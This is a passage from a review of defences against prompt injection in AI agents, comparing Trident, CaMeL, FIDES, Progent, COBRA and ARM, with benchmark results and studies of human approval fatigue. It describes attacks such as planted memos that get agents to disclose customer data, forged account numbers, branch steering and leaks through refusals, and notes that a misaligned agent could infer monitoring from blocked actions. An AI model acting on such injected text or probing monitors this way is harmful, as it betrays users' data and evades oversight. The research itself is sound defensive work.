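The LLMbda calculus limits the damage endorsement can do, since Garby and colleagues prove that no endorsement can weaken the protection of secrets. Randori's planner writes its endorsements into the program before reading any untrusted data, so injected text cannot add more. Without endorsement, the number of runs completed with no attack present fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Removing endorsement also blocked the attack that had succeeded, so the same permission enabled both the extra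 completed runs and the attack.

A second model is a poor judge of which values to endorse. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a software package for printing coloured text and finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. If a model has to confirm that this is the right package, an attacker can post a package name that contains a persuasive message. The paper therefore requires that an attacker can never get a value of their choice endorsed, though they may be able to make an endorsement fail. Before the agent starts, a classifier checks whether the task describes the needed values precisely enough to meet this requirement.

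*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) has trusted code decide when a value proposed by a model, such as a file path, can be used. The value remains untrusted until the code has put it into a standard form and checked it against trusted data. The code then releases it for one field of a call. In the caterer case, such code could release an account number only as the recipient of a payment, and only if the number matched the vendor record.

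Where no trusted record exists, *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* proposes accepting a value that several sources confirm. The method counts how many separate parties an attacker would have to corrupt to fake all the evidence, so repeating a claim on ten websites with the same owner does not raise the count. This would not help with the caterer's invoice, because the caterer is the only source for the amount.

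### Data the agent may see but not send

An agent can also disclose data through a call that looks normal. In an August 2026 study, *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues gave agents a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer. The agents could see these details but had no authority to include them in the offer. A memo from an outside source claimed that a compliance review required the offer to include them. An agent that believed the memo would disclose private data while using the right tool for the right task, with correctly formatted arguments.

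The team tested five models in 120 sessions, varying the pressure in the memo and the strictness of the privacy instructions:

| Privacy instructions | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
| Same ban, stated to override any memo | 8 of 30 |

The agents broke an explicit instruction in 40 of 90 sessions. All eight disclosures under the strictest instructions came from the three Claude models, the newest of which was Sonnet 4.6, and none came from the two DeepSeek models. When agents disclosed anything, they revealed an average of 3.25 of the four details.

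The researchers used invented profiles and captured each call before it could run, so no data left the test system. They used only one task and ran each combination once per model. The results show that instructions are not a reliable barrier, but they do not measure how often deployed agents disclose data.

Labels can stop some of these disclosures. FIDES would hide the untrusted memo from the planner, or mark the conversation as untrusted if the planner opened it. But a check on the arguments alone would pass the customer's details as trusted, because they came from the company's own records. It would miss the memo's influence on which details the agent includes, which is an implicit flow.

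Secrecy labels have a different gap. A list of permitted readers can let a support service, but not a marketing service, receive a customer's occupation, but it cannot let a service receive the occupation for one purpose and not for another.

Dong and colleagues therefore propose a monitor whose rules specify the data, its source, the purpose, the destination and the field of the call. The monitor takes the purpose and destination from trusted settings, so neither a memo nor a model can change them. In a small test with prepared calls, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones.

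This monitor recognises only exact copies and a few conversions its developers have registered, such as income to customer tier, so a paraphrase could get past it. A system that carries labels through the model would catch the paraphrase. But once the planner had read the customer's profile, that system would also treat every offer as private, even one that used nothing from the profile.

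## Tasks whose plan depends on untrusted data

Labels and fixed plans work best when the user's request already determines what the agent should do. The original caterer request doesn't, because the user asks the agent to handle whatever requests the email contains. This makes the task data-dependent, meaning that the right tool calls depend on the email's contents. Costa and colleagues classify only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data-dependent, mostly in banking and Slack. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo without ever revising a plan.

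### Degrees of dependence

*Trident*, published in November 2026, sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content:

- **No dependence.** The user asks the agent to email Jane that they will be 15 minutes late. The request names every action.
- **Partial dependence.** The user asks for help with the pending tasks in Jane's email about this weekend's buffet. The request fixes the sender and the subject, but the email determines what to do.
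- **Full dependence.** The user says "Do what Jane's email says." The request fixes only where to look.

With full dependence, no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's, because the user has said nothing that would rule out the attacker's instruction. A defence can at most guarantee that it prevents harm. Partial dependence gives a policy more information. In some cases, the request names the action and the content determines only whether a condition is met, such as whether a venue is confirmed. In others, including the caterer's, the content determines which actions to take and how many.

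### Where a fixed plan fails

A program written in advance can branch on conditions that the planner foresees. It has more trouble with a request such as "run the tests and fix the failures", an example from *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026). The outline of the work is obvious, but each edit depends on the latest failure log and changes the next one. Similarly, if an online service changes, an agent that uses it may have to look up the new documentation and send its requests elsewhere, while an agent with a fixed plan just repeats the call that failed.

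The planner could try to write a branch for every possibility. *Kaer* (2026), which proposes a safe way for teams of agents to repair their plans, argues that such a plan ends up either too complex to analyse or so permissive that it is open to prompt injection.

### Three models and a monitor

Trident lets untrusted text influence the plan but limits the influence. It has three language models, and a reference monitor checks everything they produce:

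- The planner chooses the actions. It sees the user's request, the tool descriptions and the monitor's replies, but no untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers the planner's questions about it. It has no tools, and it starts each question with no memory of earlier ones.
- The policy writer drafts the rules for the task from the user's request, the tool descriptions and the administrator's own rules. It finishes before the agent reads any data.

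The policy writer is separate because the planner's requests already reflect what the planner has learned from the email. If those requests could lead to new rules, an attacker could influence the rules through them.

The monitor stores untrusted results under names, as in the dual-LLM pattern, so the planner can pass a sealed value to a tool without reading it. The planner may also ask the quarantined model a question and read the answer, if the question has a fixed, finite set of possible answers. FIDES also allows such questions, but unlike Trident, it keeps no running total of how much information the answers reveal over a task.

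The rules come in three layers, and an ordinary call has to pass all of them. The administrator's root policy applies to every task, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. The task ceiling limits what the agent may do in this task without further permission from the user. The task policy states what the agent may do at the moment.

For the caterer's email, a run goes as follows:

1. The policy writer produces a ceiling of one payment, plus messages to Jane and to one vendor contact. The first task policy allows the agent only to read Jane's email and reply to her. The policy writer also selects a payment rule from the administrator's library, with the account number left blank.
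2. The planner asks for the email. The monitor stores the text and returns a name for it.
3. The planner sends the quarantined model a form with four questions: whether the email contains an invoice, which of three approved vendors sent it, what the amount is, and how to word a reply. The planner reads the first two answers. The other two stay sealed.
4. The planner looks up the vendor in the company's records. The monitor takes the account number from that record and fills in the blank, which activates the payment rule.
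5. The planner proposes the payment with the sealed amount. The monitor checks that the amount is at most $5,000, makes the payment and retires the rule, which permits only one use.

So the agent's permissions grow during the task, but only in ways that the monitor checked before anyone read the email.

Suppose the caterer also asks for a small damage fee. A second payment to the same account passes the root policy but exceeds the ceiling, so the monitor shows the user the exact call and requests approval. The approval is valid once, so the monitor requires a new approval if the planner proposes the same payment again. The user can instead request a new rule, which the policy writer drafts, the monitor checks against the root policy, and the user confirms. A payment to the attacker's account fails the root policy, so the monitor refuses it without requesting approval.

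If a call exceeds the task's rules but all its inputs are trusted, the monitor doesn't ask the user. It approves the call if the root policy allows it. This reduces the number of requests to the user and is reasonable when planted text is the only threat. But values that the planner makes up also count as trusted, so only the root policy would constrain a misaligned planner.

### What each answer costs

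Before a task starts, the administrator sets two budgets in bits. The influence budget, b, pays for answers that the planner reads. An answer with n possible values costs

log₂ n bits

whatever the answer turns out to be. A yes-or-no question costs 1 bit, and a count from 0 to 7 costs 3. If a list could vary in length, the monitor charges for the length as well, because an attacker could use it to send a signal.

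The first question on the invoice form has two possible answers, so it counts as 1 bit. The second has three, one for each vendor, so it counts as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The total is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits because the planner might receive any of 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of answers. The amount and the drafted reply add nothing to the total because the planner never receives them.

The feedback budget, s, limits how much the planner can learn about whether its actions worked. An attacker could cause a query to fail or a payment to be refused, so each report of success or failure uses 1 bit of this budget unless the planner could already have predicted it. When either budget is too low to cover the next deduction, the monitor withholds the information.

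*Trident* proves that, with everything else held fixed, an attacker who changes the untrusted text can select among at most

2^(b + s)

observable traces. A trace is the record of what the planner proposed, how the monitor replied and which calls ran. "Everything else" includes the user's request, the random choices of the models and the user's answers to approval requests. The proofs, which a computer has checked, do not assume that any of the models behaves well.

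The possible runs form a tree, and the proof is a count of its branches. The run can split at each charged reply, and a reply charged c bits can split it at most 2^c ways. If r bits remain before the reply, r − c remain after it. So if each branch leads to at most 2^(r−c) endings, together they lead to at most 2^c × 2^(r−c) = 2^r. Repeating this step from the ends of the tree back to its start, where b + s bits remain, gives the theorem.

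With budgets of 3 and 2 bits, for example, the limit is 32 traces, but a run with one invoice form and one payment has only ten possible traces. In one, the form fails. In three, it reports no invoice and one of three vendors. In the other six, it reports an invoice from one of the three vendors, and the payment then either succeeds or fails.

If both budgets are zero, there is only one trace, and no text the attacker writes can change the plan. A fixed plan without branches offers the same protection, so it is at one end of the range the theorem describes.

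This accounting also avoids label creep, where one untrusted answer would mark everything the planner decides afterwards as untrusted. Trident labels the data, but for the planner's decisions it counts bits instead.

### How loose the bound is

The limit doubles with each additional bit. In tests on data-dependent tasks, the monitor counted between 19 and 26 bits of influence and between 5 and 10 bits of feedback for the median run, depending on the model. Even the two lower figures add up to 24 bits, which allow 2^24, or about 16.8 million, traces. The theorem doesn't establish how many of those traces are harmful, and a single harmful trace would be enough to cause damage.

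Some of the bits the monitor counts don't help the planner. In one run, a user wanted the agent to compare two suppliers' offers and pay the cheaper one that could deliver on time. The attacker had added a false account number to one of the offers. The planner asked whether each supplier could meet the deadline (1 bit each) and which of six past transactions was with the chosen supplier (2.8 bits, since "none" was also a possible answer). It then paid the correct account, which it took from that transaction. The monitor counted another 6 bits for the number of records in the payment tool's reply, more than for all the planner's questions together.

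The limit also does not cover data that stays sealed. For example, payments of $400 and $4,900 can belong to the same trace if the amount came from the email.

In the main tests, the Trident team set the budgets too high to have an effect, so the low attack success rates came from sealed values, policies and user approvals. The team then estimated the effect of real limits by replaying the recorded runs. With each budget capped at 32 bits and GPT-4.1 as the model, the attack success rate fell from 4.1% to 3.1% when every approval request was granted, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. With the other three models, the cap reduced attack success to between 0.5% and 1.8% but lowered task completion by 8 to 15 percentage points. In practice, the planner can see how much budget remains and might plan to use less of it.

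A budget does rule out passing a long text to the planner through many small questions. The planted text in these tests was about 428 characters long, or 3,424 bits at 8 bits per character. An undefended planner typically received at least 376 of those characters. No Trident planner received a piece longer than 46 characters, and every piece of 24 characters or more also appeared in runs without an attack or in the planner's own proposals.

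### Comparison with CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

Because AgentDojo has so few data-dependent tasks, the team built a benchmark called ReplanInject. Of its 45 tasks, two do not depend on content, 40 depend on it partially and three depend on it fully. The attacker's text always sits inside content that the agent has to use, so a defence cannot succeed by ignoring that content. Each task has two attacker goals, and the attack text comes in four styles, such as a passage in the author's own voice or a forged system notice. That makes 360 attacked runs, which the team repeated three times.

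The tests compare Trident with three systems: CaMeL, which fixes a program in advance; FIDES, which labels the planner's conversation; and Progent, which updates its policy as results arrive. FIDES appears twice because its released software can ask the user to approve a call that its policy would otherwise refuse.

The tables give two attack success rates. In one, the user grants every request. In the other, a perfect reviewer rejects every request that shows the attacker's call. Actual users would fall somewhere between. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1:

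| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, all requests granted | Attack success, perfect reviewer | Requests per attacked run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% | – | – | $0.012 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0.0% | – | – | $0.034 |
| Progent | 76.3% | 64.0% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 1.27 | $0.028 |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 26.8% | 0.1% | – | – | $0.025 |
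| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 46.0% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.65 | $0.026 |
| Trident | 68.0% | 64.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.55 | $0.119 |

On ReplanInject, the first figure in each cell is for GPT-4.1 and the second for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, all requests granted | Attack success, perfect reviewer | Requests per attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% / 58.9% | 68.1% / 12.9% | – | – |
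| CaMeL | 9.8% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | – | – |
| Progent | 35.4% / 55.7% | 33.1% / 7.0% | 11.9% / 5.8% | 2.09 / 1.17 |
| FIDES | 5.1% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% | – | – |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% / 75.2% | 6.5% / 6.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.19 / 1.46 |
| Trident | 54.2% / 64.4% | 4.1% / 3.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.91 / 1.18 |

A ReplanInject run with Trident cost between $0.10 and $0.24, depending on the model. A run with Progent cost between $0.012 and $0.102, and a run with an undefended agent cost at most $0.045.

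CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped nearly every attack but completed few tasks, partly because of the fixed plan. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its data rules also blocked a legitimate call because the call depended on untrusted content. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. CaMeL completed the task in 116 runs. More permissive rules might have raised that number but reduced security.

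Progent's planner and the model that updates its policy both read the email. Some attacks therefore succeeded even with a perfect reviewer, because the attacker's call ran without appearing in any request to the reviewer.

With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident did. Its advantage came from the 18 tasks in which the choice of actions depends on untrusted data, where it asked the user for approval about twice per run. If the user would grant at most one request per run, Trident completed slightly more (57.3% compared with 54.7%). The FIDES planner also read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of these runs, and after that only the user's review could stop an attacker from causing a harmful call. Trident's root policy still applies to calls the user has approved.

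Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs on those 18 tasks across four models. The team read 48 of the failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18, the quarantined model answered wrongly or the planner stopped too early. Only one failed because the planner needed text that Trident kept sealed. Better models might therefore recover much of the lost utility without changing the design.

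When the user granted every request, the same tasks produced 148 of the 175 successful attacks. In these tasks, an attacker's call looks like one more thing the caterer wants. On the three tasks with full dependence, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks succeeded when every request was granted.

The zeros above therefore depend heavily on the reviewer being perfect. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of Trident's requests in attacked runs showed the attacker's call, so a user used to approving legitimate requests would have to notice the rare bad one. If the user wrongly approved one in ten of those, at most 0.6% of attacks would have succeeded. Attacks designed against Trident were harder to review. The most effective one presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had asked for, and it succeeded 10.0% of the time when every request was granted. An attempt to overwhelm the user with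 requests did not increase their number.

### Choices that favour or handicap Trident

The team that designed Trident also designed the ReplanInject benchmark, and 43 of the benchmark's 45 tasks need what Trident was built to provide. AgentDojo is a partial check because other researchers wrote its tasks. Trident also completed more attacked runs than the two stricter designs on AgentDojo's 20 data-dependent tasks. It completed between 52.7% and 64.4%, while CaMeL and FIDES without approvals completed between 13.7% and 21.9%. Progent completed between 50.0% and 76.7%, but had attack success rates of up to 14.4%.

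The Trident team's scores for FIDES, 25.8% with GPT-4.1 and 38.1% with Sonnet 4.5, may understate how well it performs. In Costa and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the environment, while enforcing its policies. The models, rules and software versions all differed, so the reason for the gap isn't clear.

The team wrote Trident's root policies by hand, along with some of the forms the planner uses. To test how much the policies mattered, it repeated the ReplanInject test with generic ones that allow all reading and require a task rule or an approval for every change. With GPT-4.1, Trident then completed 52.5% of attacked runs instead of 54.2%. When every request was granted, the attack success rate rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. Requests to the user rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per run. Careful root policies mainly replaced requests to the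 user with automatic refusals.

The choice of models matters more. The team avoided the latest frontier models because their training makes them resist the kinds of attack these benchmarks use, and a defence cannot show any benefit if the attacks already fail. This is a fair way to measure what Trident adds to a weak model, but it leaves open how much Trident would add to a strong one.

### Whether newer models still need this

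Trident is expensive, and it completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent when nobody is attacking. These drawbacks would be hard to justify if models could resist attacks by themselves, and some models come close. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that, by the company's figures, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

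Training can make an agent resist injected text while still letting it change its plan in response to data. *SecPO* (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. In one task, the user wanted to replace a pair of running shoes if their rating was below 4.0. The agent found a rating of 3.2, searched for another pair within the budget and bought it. On AgentDyn, the trained model completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as before training, whereas all the defences in the tables give up some utility.

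However, resistance varies a great deal between models of the same generation. In Schneier's figures, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against the most capable version of GPT-5.6 and in 43.9% against the weakest. *INFUSE* (2026) found that newer models are not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against all of them. Model family and training method predicted resistance better than capability did.

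A good score in one setting is also weak evidence of a good score in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Scores also depend on the attacker's strength. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the same tests with increasingly strong attacking models, the average share of scenarios that seven target models withstood for 150 attempts fell from 42.1% to 23.1%.

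Data-dependent tasks are particularly hard to secure. Without any defence, Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks on AgentDojo, but attacks succeeded in 12.9% of its runs on ReplanInject. The injected instruction in AgentDojo is usually unrelated to the task, so a model can learn to treat it as suspicious. On ReplanInject, the user has asked the agent to act on the text that contains the injected instruction. Newer models may well do better on ReplanInject, but a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is not evidence that they will.

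In many runs, the agent resisted the attack but still failed to finish the user's task. Undefended Sonnet 4.5 completed 88.9% of ReplanInject tasks without an attack and 58.9% with one, and successful attacks can account for at most 12.9 points of that 30-point drop.

With Trident, Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.4% of tasks under attack, somewhat more than without it, and at most about 71% when there was no attack. The undefended agent completes more tasks overall unless at least three quarters of runs contain an attack. Whether Trident is worth using with such a model therefore depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

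## Attacks that succeed through permitted actions

Suppose every effect of the model passes through the proxy, and the proxy enforces its policy without error. An attack can then succeed only if one of the other two premises of the containment argument fails. Either the proxy decides on false facts, or the policy permits something harmful on true ones. Researchers have published attacks of both kinds:

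| Attack | Outcome | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Branch steering | The agent takes a harmful path that its plan already contains | True inputs |
| False values | A permitted call carries the wrong amount, recipient or text | True inputs |
| Unexamined approval | The user approves an action they would not want | True inputs |
| Misleading answer | The agent's reply leads the user to a bad decision | Adequacy |
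| Leak through refusals | A permitted message passes on what a refused call revealed | Adequacy |
| Harmful combination | Permitted steps together do something the user forbade | Adequacy |

An approval counts as an input because the proxy treats it as evidence that the user wants the action.

### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues identified branch steering in their computer-use version of CaMeL, where a vision model's report on the screen determines which planned branch runs. An attacker can display something that the model will misreport. In their test, the agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice and was taken to the attacker's site. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the attack did not violate control-flow integrity.

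The team tried to catch such deceptions by checking the vision model's report against the page's underlying code and, in another check, by consulting an independent model. Both tested attacks got past these checks, even when the team accepted many false alarms. The independent check also raised token use from 1.88 times that of an undefended agent to 6.57 times.

These agents lack data-flow integrity. An agent has this property if the outcome stays within what the user authorised, even when it depends on untrusted data. The property covers the values in a call and the choice between branches. Suppose the user authorises a payment to the caterer only if the invoice matches the order, and the program contains a branch for each case. If the agent receives a false report of a match, it makes a payment that the plan contains but the user did not authorise.

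*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) measures the problem with STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers, warehouse logistics and drug dosages. The researchers could run 74 of its attack configurations on existing agents. Of these, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against an ordinary agent using UI-TARS, a small vision model, and 65 (87.8%) succeeded against the computer-use version of CaMeL, with GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS reading the screen.

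Isolating the planner therefore prevented almost none of these attacks, most of which the team designed to work within a plan. One group of attacks was meant to add an action from outside the plan, and 89% of those also succeeded against the CaMeL version. That agent cannot leave its plan, so actions already in the plan could presumably cause the same harm. Both agents used the same small model to read the screen, and a stronger model might be harder to deceive.

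### How COBRA limits each branch

The same team built COBRA, which restricts what each branch can do:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If the task needs a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it.
2. Still before the agent reads any untrusted content, a model attaches constraints to each branch. They list the sites and tools it may use and the values that certain fields may take.
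3. An interpreter runs the program and selects branches based on the vision model's reports.
4. Ordinary software works out which constraints apply to the current branch, and two proxies check every web request and tool call against them. Permissions from one branch expire when the program moves to another.

COBRA checks requests because a web request, unlike a click, shows which operation it will perform.

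None of the 199 attack runs on STEER-Bench succeeded against COBRA. When the team switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of them succeeded. COBRA retained 97% of benign utility and blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 runs without an attack.

COBRA does not make the vision model's report true. It limits the damage that a false report can cause, so more now depends on the adequacy of the constraints. Zingrillo and colleagues list several things that their checks do not establish:

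- **Whether a branch condition is true.** If the program pays only when the goods have arrived, COBRA can fix the payee but cannot confirm the delivery. The planner is supposed to recognise such conditions and ask the user about them in advance.
- **How often a permitted request occurs.** COBRA checks each request separately and does not count repetitions.
- **What free text means.** Two comments posted to the same page may differ only in that one is offensive.
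- **Values missing from the request.** A checkout request may list the items but not the price on the screen.
- **What the server does with a request.** In a published benchmark of malicious tools, COBRA blocked 1,210 of 1,223 attacks. The other 13 used exactly the same call as the legitimate task, and the harm occurred on the server.

A model also writes the constraints, and it can make mistakes. The team compared 30 model-written sets of constraints with sets that people had written in advance, and 28 gave the right decision on every test. One of the other two was too strict. The other permitted an operation that the user had not authorised, and a proxy that enforced it perfectly would still allow that operation.

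With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, well below the 51.0% that an ordinary agent completed with the same model. A cheaper combination, with GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS for the screen, completed 36.8%. UI-TARS alone completed 23.5%, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of COBRA from the benefit of a much stronger planner.

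COBRA also needs a description of the operations each website offers. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. On the WASP benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without these descriptions, and none succeeded with them. Few sites have a reason to publish such descriptions. The team's tool for generating them automatically covered every necessary operation in 18 of 25 website tasks, and people would still have to review the results and keep them up to date.

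### False values in permitted calls

An attacker can also change a value the agent uses without changing which actions it takes. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves a dispute over a damaged item at an online marketplace. The user has told the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. If the agent accepts the buyer's figure, it still uses the right tool for the right customer but pays too much.

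The team at Amazon counts text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, whether or not it reads like an instruction. For example, the buyer may explain what went wrong but may not set the amount. This definition matters because many defences look for commands, so they can miss an attack that consists of a false statement of fact.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 90 cases in office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. A defence that detects and removes injected text reduced the success rate of attacks that directly stated the attacker's goal to 2.4%, but attacks that made a false claim about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A defence that restricts tool calls with a policy only reduced the success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. The attacker's call used a tool the task required, and the right value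 became known only during the task, so the call did not violate the policy.

The best-tested remedy is to accept an important value only from a source with authority over it. COBRA applies this rule. Against a group of 33 STEER-Bench attacks that supply such a value through untrusted content, the rule reduced the success rate from 55% to zero.

The drawback is that the agent has to stop and ask when no authorised source exists, as COBRA did in 20 of 22 such cases. Zingrillo and colleagues later added a simulated user to answer the questions. When the user supplied the missing value, the agent completed 10 of 11 tasks without an attack. When the user told it to use the record on file, it completed none, but stopped safely each time.

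The rule also does not help if the authorised source lies. If the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund, the buyer is the right source for the answer, even if that answer is false. Zhang and colleagues call this misinformation and do not count it as prompt injection, since detecting it usually requires independent evidence. But the containment argument assumes that inputs are true, and a false answer breaks that assumption even when it comes from an authorised source.

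### Misleading answers

An agent's answer is an effect, and it can do harm without any further tool call. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes a case in which a user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, and one of the invitations contained text planted by an attacker. When the user thanked the assistant, it recommended investing in a crowdfunding project the attacker had chosen and gave a link. A proxy could intercept that reply, but if the policy lets the assistant answer in its own words, the proxy has no fixed rule for telling honest advice from planted advice.

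People seldom notice the difference either. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one task, participants chose between job applicants after a hidden note in a CV had changed the agent's ranking. In another, an altered questionnaire distorted a medical report. The researchers then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

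Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Across the study, only 2.7% correctly identified an attack. In the disclaimer group, 6.8% of technical experts noticed problems, compared with 9.6% of other participants. That difference amounts to a few people, so it is safer to conclude only that expertise did not help.

Warnings helped somewhat. A reminder beside every reply raised the share who noticed something to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of these groups, so the difference between the two warnings is uncertain. Even with the alert, three quarters of people noticed nothing. The alert also appeared only when the output was suspicious, so a real product would need a detector to trigger it, and a good attack might not set it off.

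### What refusals reveal

A proxy can leak information by correctly refusing a request. *Causality Laundering* describes an agent that tries to read a protected file and receives a refusal. If a missing file would have produced a different error, the agent learns that the file exists and can pass this on in a later, permitted email. Labels miss this implicit flow because they follow the data that successful calls return, and the agent never received any of the file's contents.

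One refusal reveals little, but over many attempts an agent could map which resources a system protects. If each of n calls may be allowed or refused, the agent can use the results to distinguish up to 2^n situations, or 1,024 for ten calls. The paper also cites evidence that frontier agents can infer from blocked actions alone that they are being monitored, which would be useful to a misaligned agent.

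The paper's countermeasure is part of ARM, its proxy between the model and the tools. ARM records every refusal, treats the next call as influenced by it, and blocks that call. In a scripted test, ARM stopped the revealing email, while a simpler version that only checked whether values had appeared in earlier calls let it through. ARM also blocked attacks that the simpler version missed in two other scenarios, though those attacks involved the origins of data rather than refusals. Each decision took less than a millisecond.

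The evidence is weak because it comes from a single scripted scenario, with no language model and no measurement of false alarms. ARM also links a refusal only to the next call, so an agent might escape detection by waiting several calls before passing on what it had learned.

ARM could block a lot of legitimate work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents normally look for another way to do a task after a refusal. ARM would block that second attempt even if it were innocent. As published, ARM's algorithm also appears to treat that block as a new refusal, so it would then block the third attempt, and so on.

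The feedback budget in *Trident* is a milder approach, because the agent can continue after a refusal but learns only so much from it.

Both approaches conflict with making refusals helpful. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, the proxy gave a reason for each rejection, and the agent completed more tasks. A detailed reason helps an honest agent find a permitted alternative, but a dishonest agent can also use it to learn more about what the policy protects.

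### Approvals that nobody examines

Many proxies send difficult cases to a person. Trident, for example, had a zero attack success rate on data-dependent tasks under the assumption that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Studies from 2026 show that actual reviewers make many mistakes.

The largest measurement is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Once per session, the company replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue.

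The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with real projects. But users of the product show a similar habit in real use, approving 97% of permission requests, although most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they examine plans more closely or because plans need correction more often.

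Other studies suggest why people stop reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

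Letting users write the rules in advance did not solve this in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

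The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 81.4% of rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who reviewed each action individually let through 40.3%. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, a traveller might welcome a $12 insurance policy they had not requested. Yan measured whether an action exceeded the task, not whether the person later regretted it.

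### Requests that show the consequence

Some requests are hard to judge even for an attentive person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient, tool and file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

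The team asked 80 people to make 960 decisions on such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
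| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display included a sentence saying that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice records and would send it to the auditor. More information was clearly associated with fewer bad approvals, but it is less certain that organising the information helped. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last display than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

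Better requests take about twice as much time as the short description, and reviewers still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe ones. These reviewers also did not face the boredom of real work, where almost every request is legitimate.

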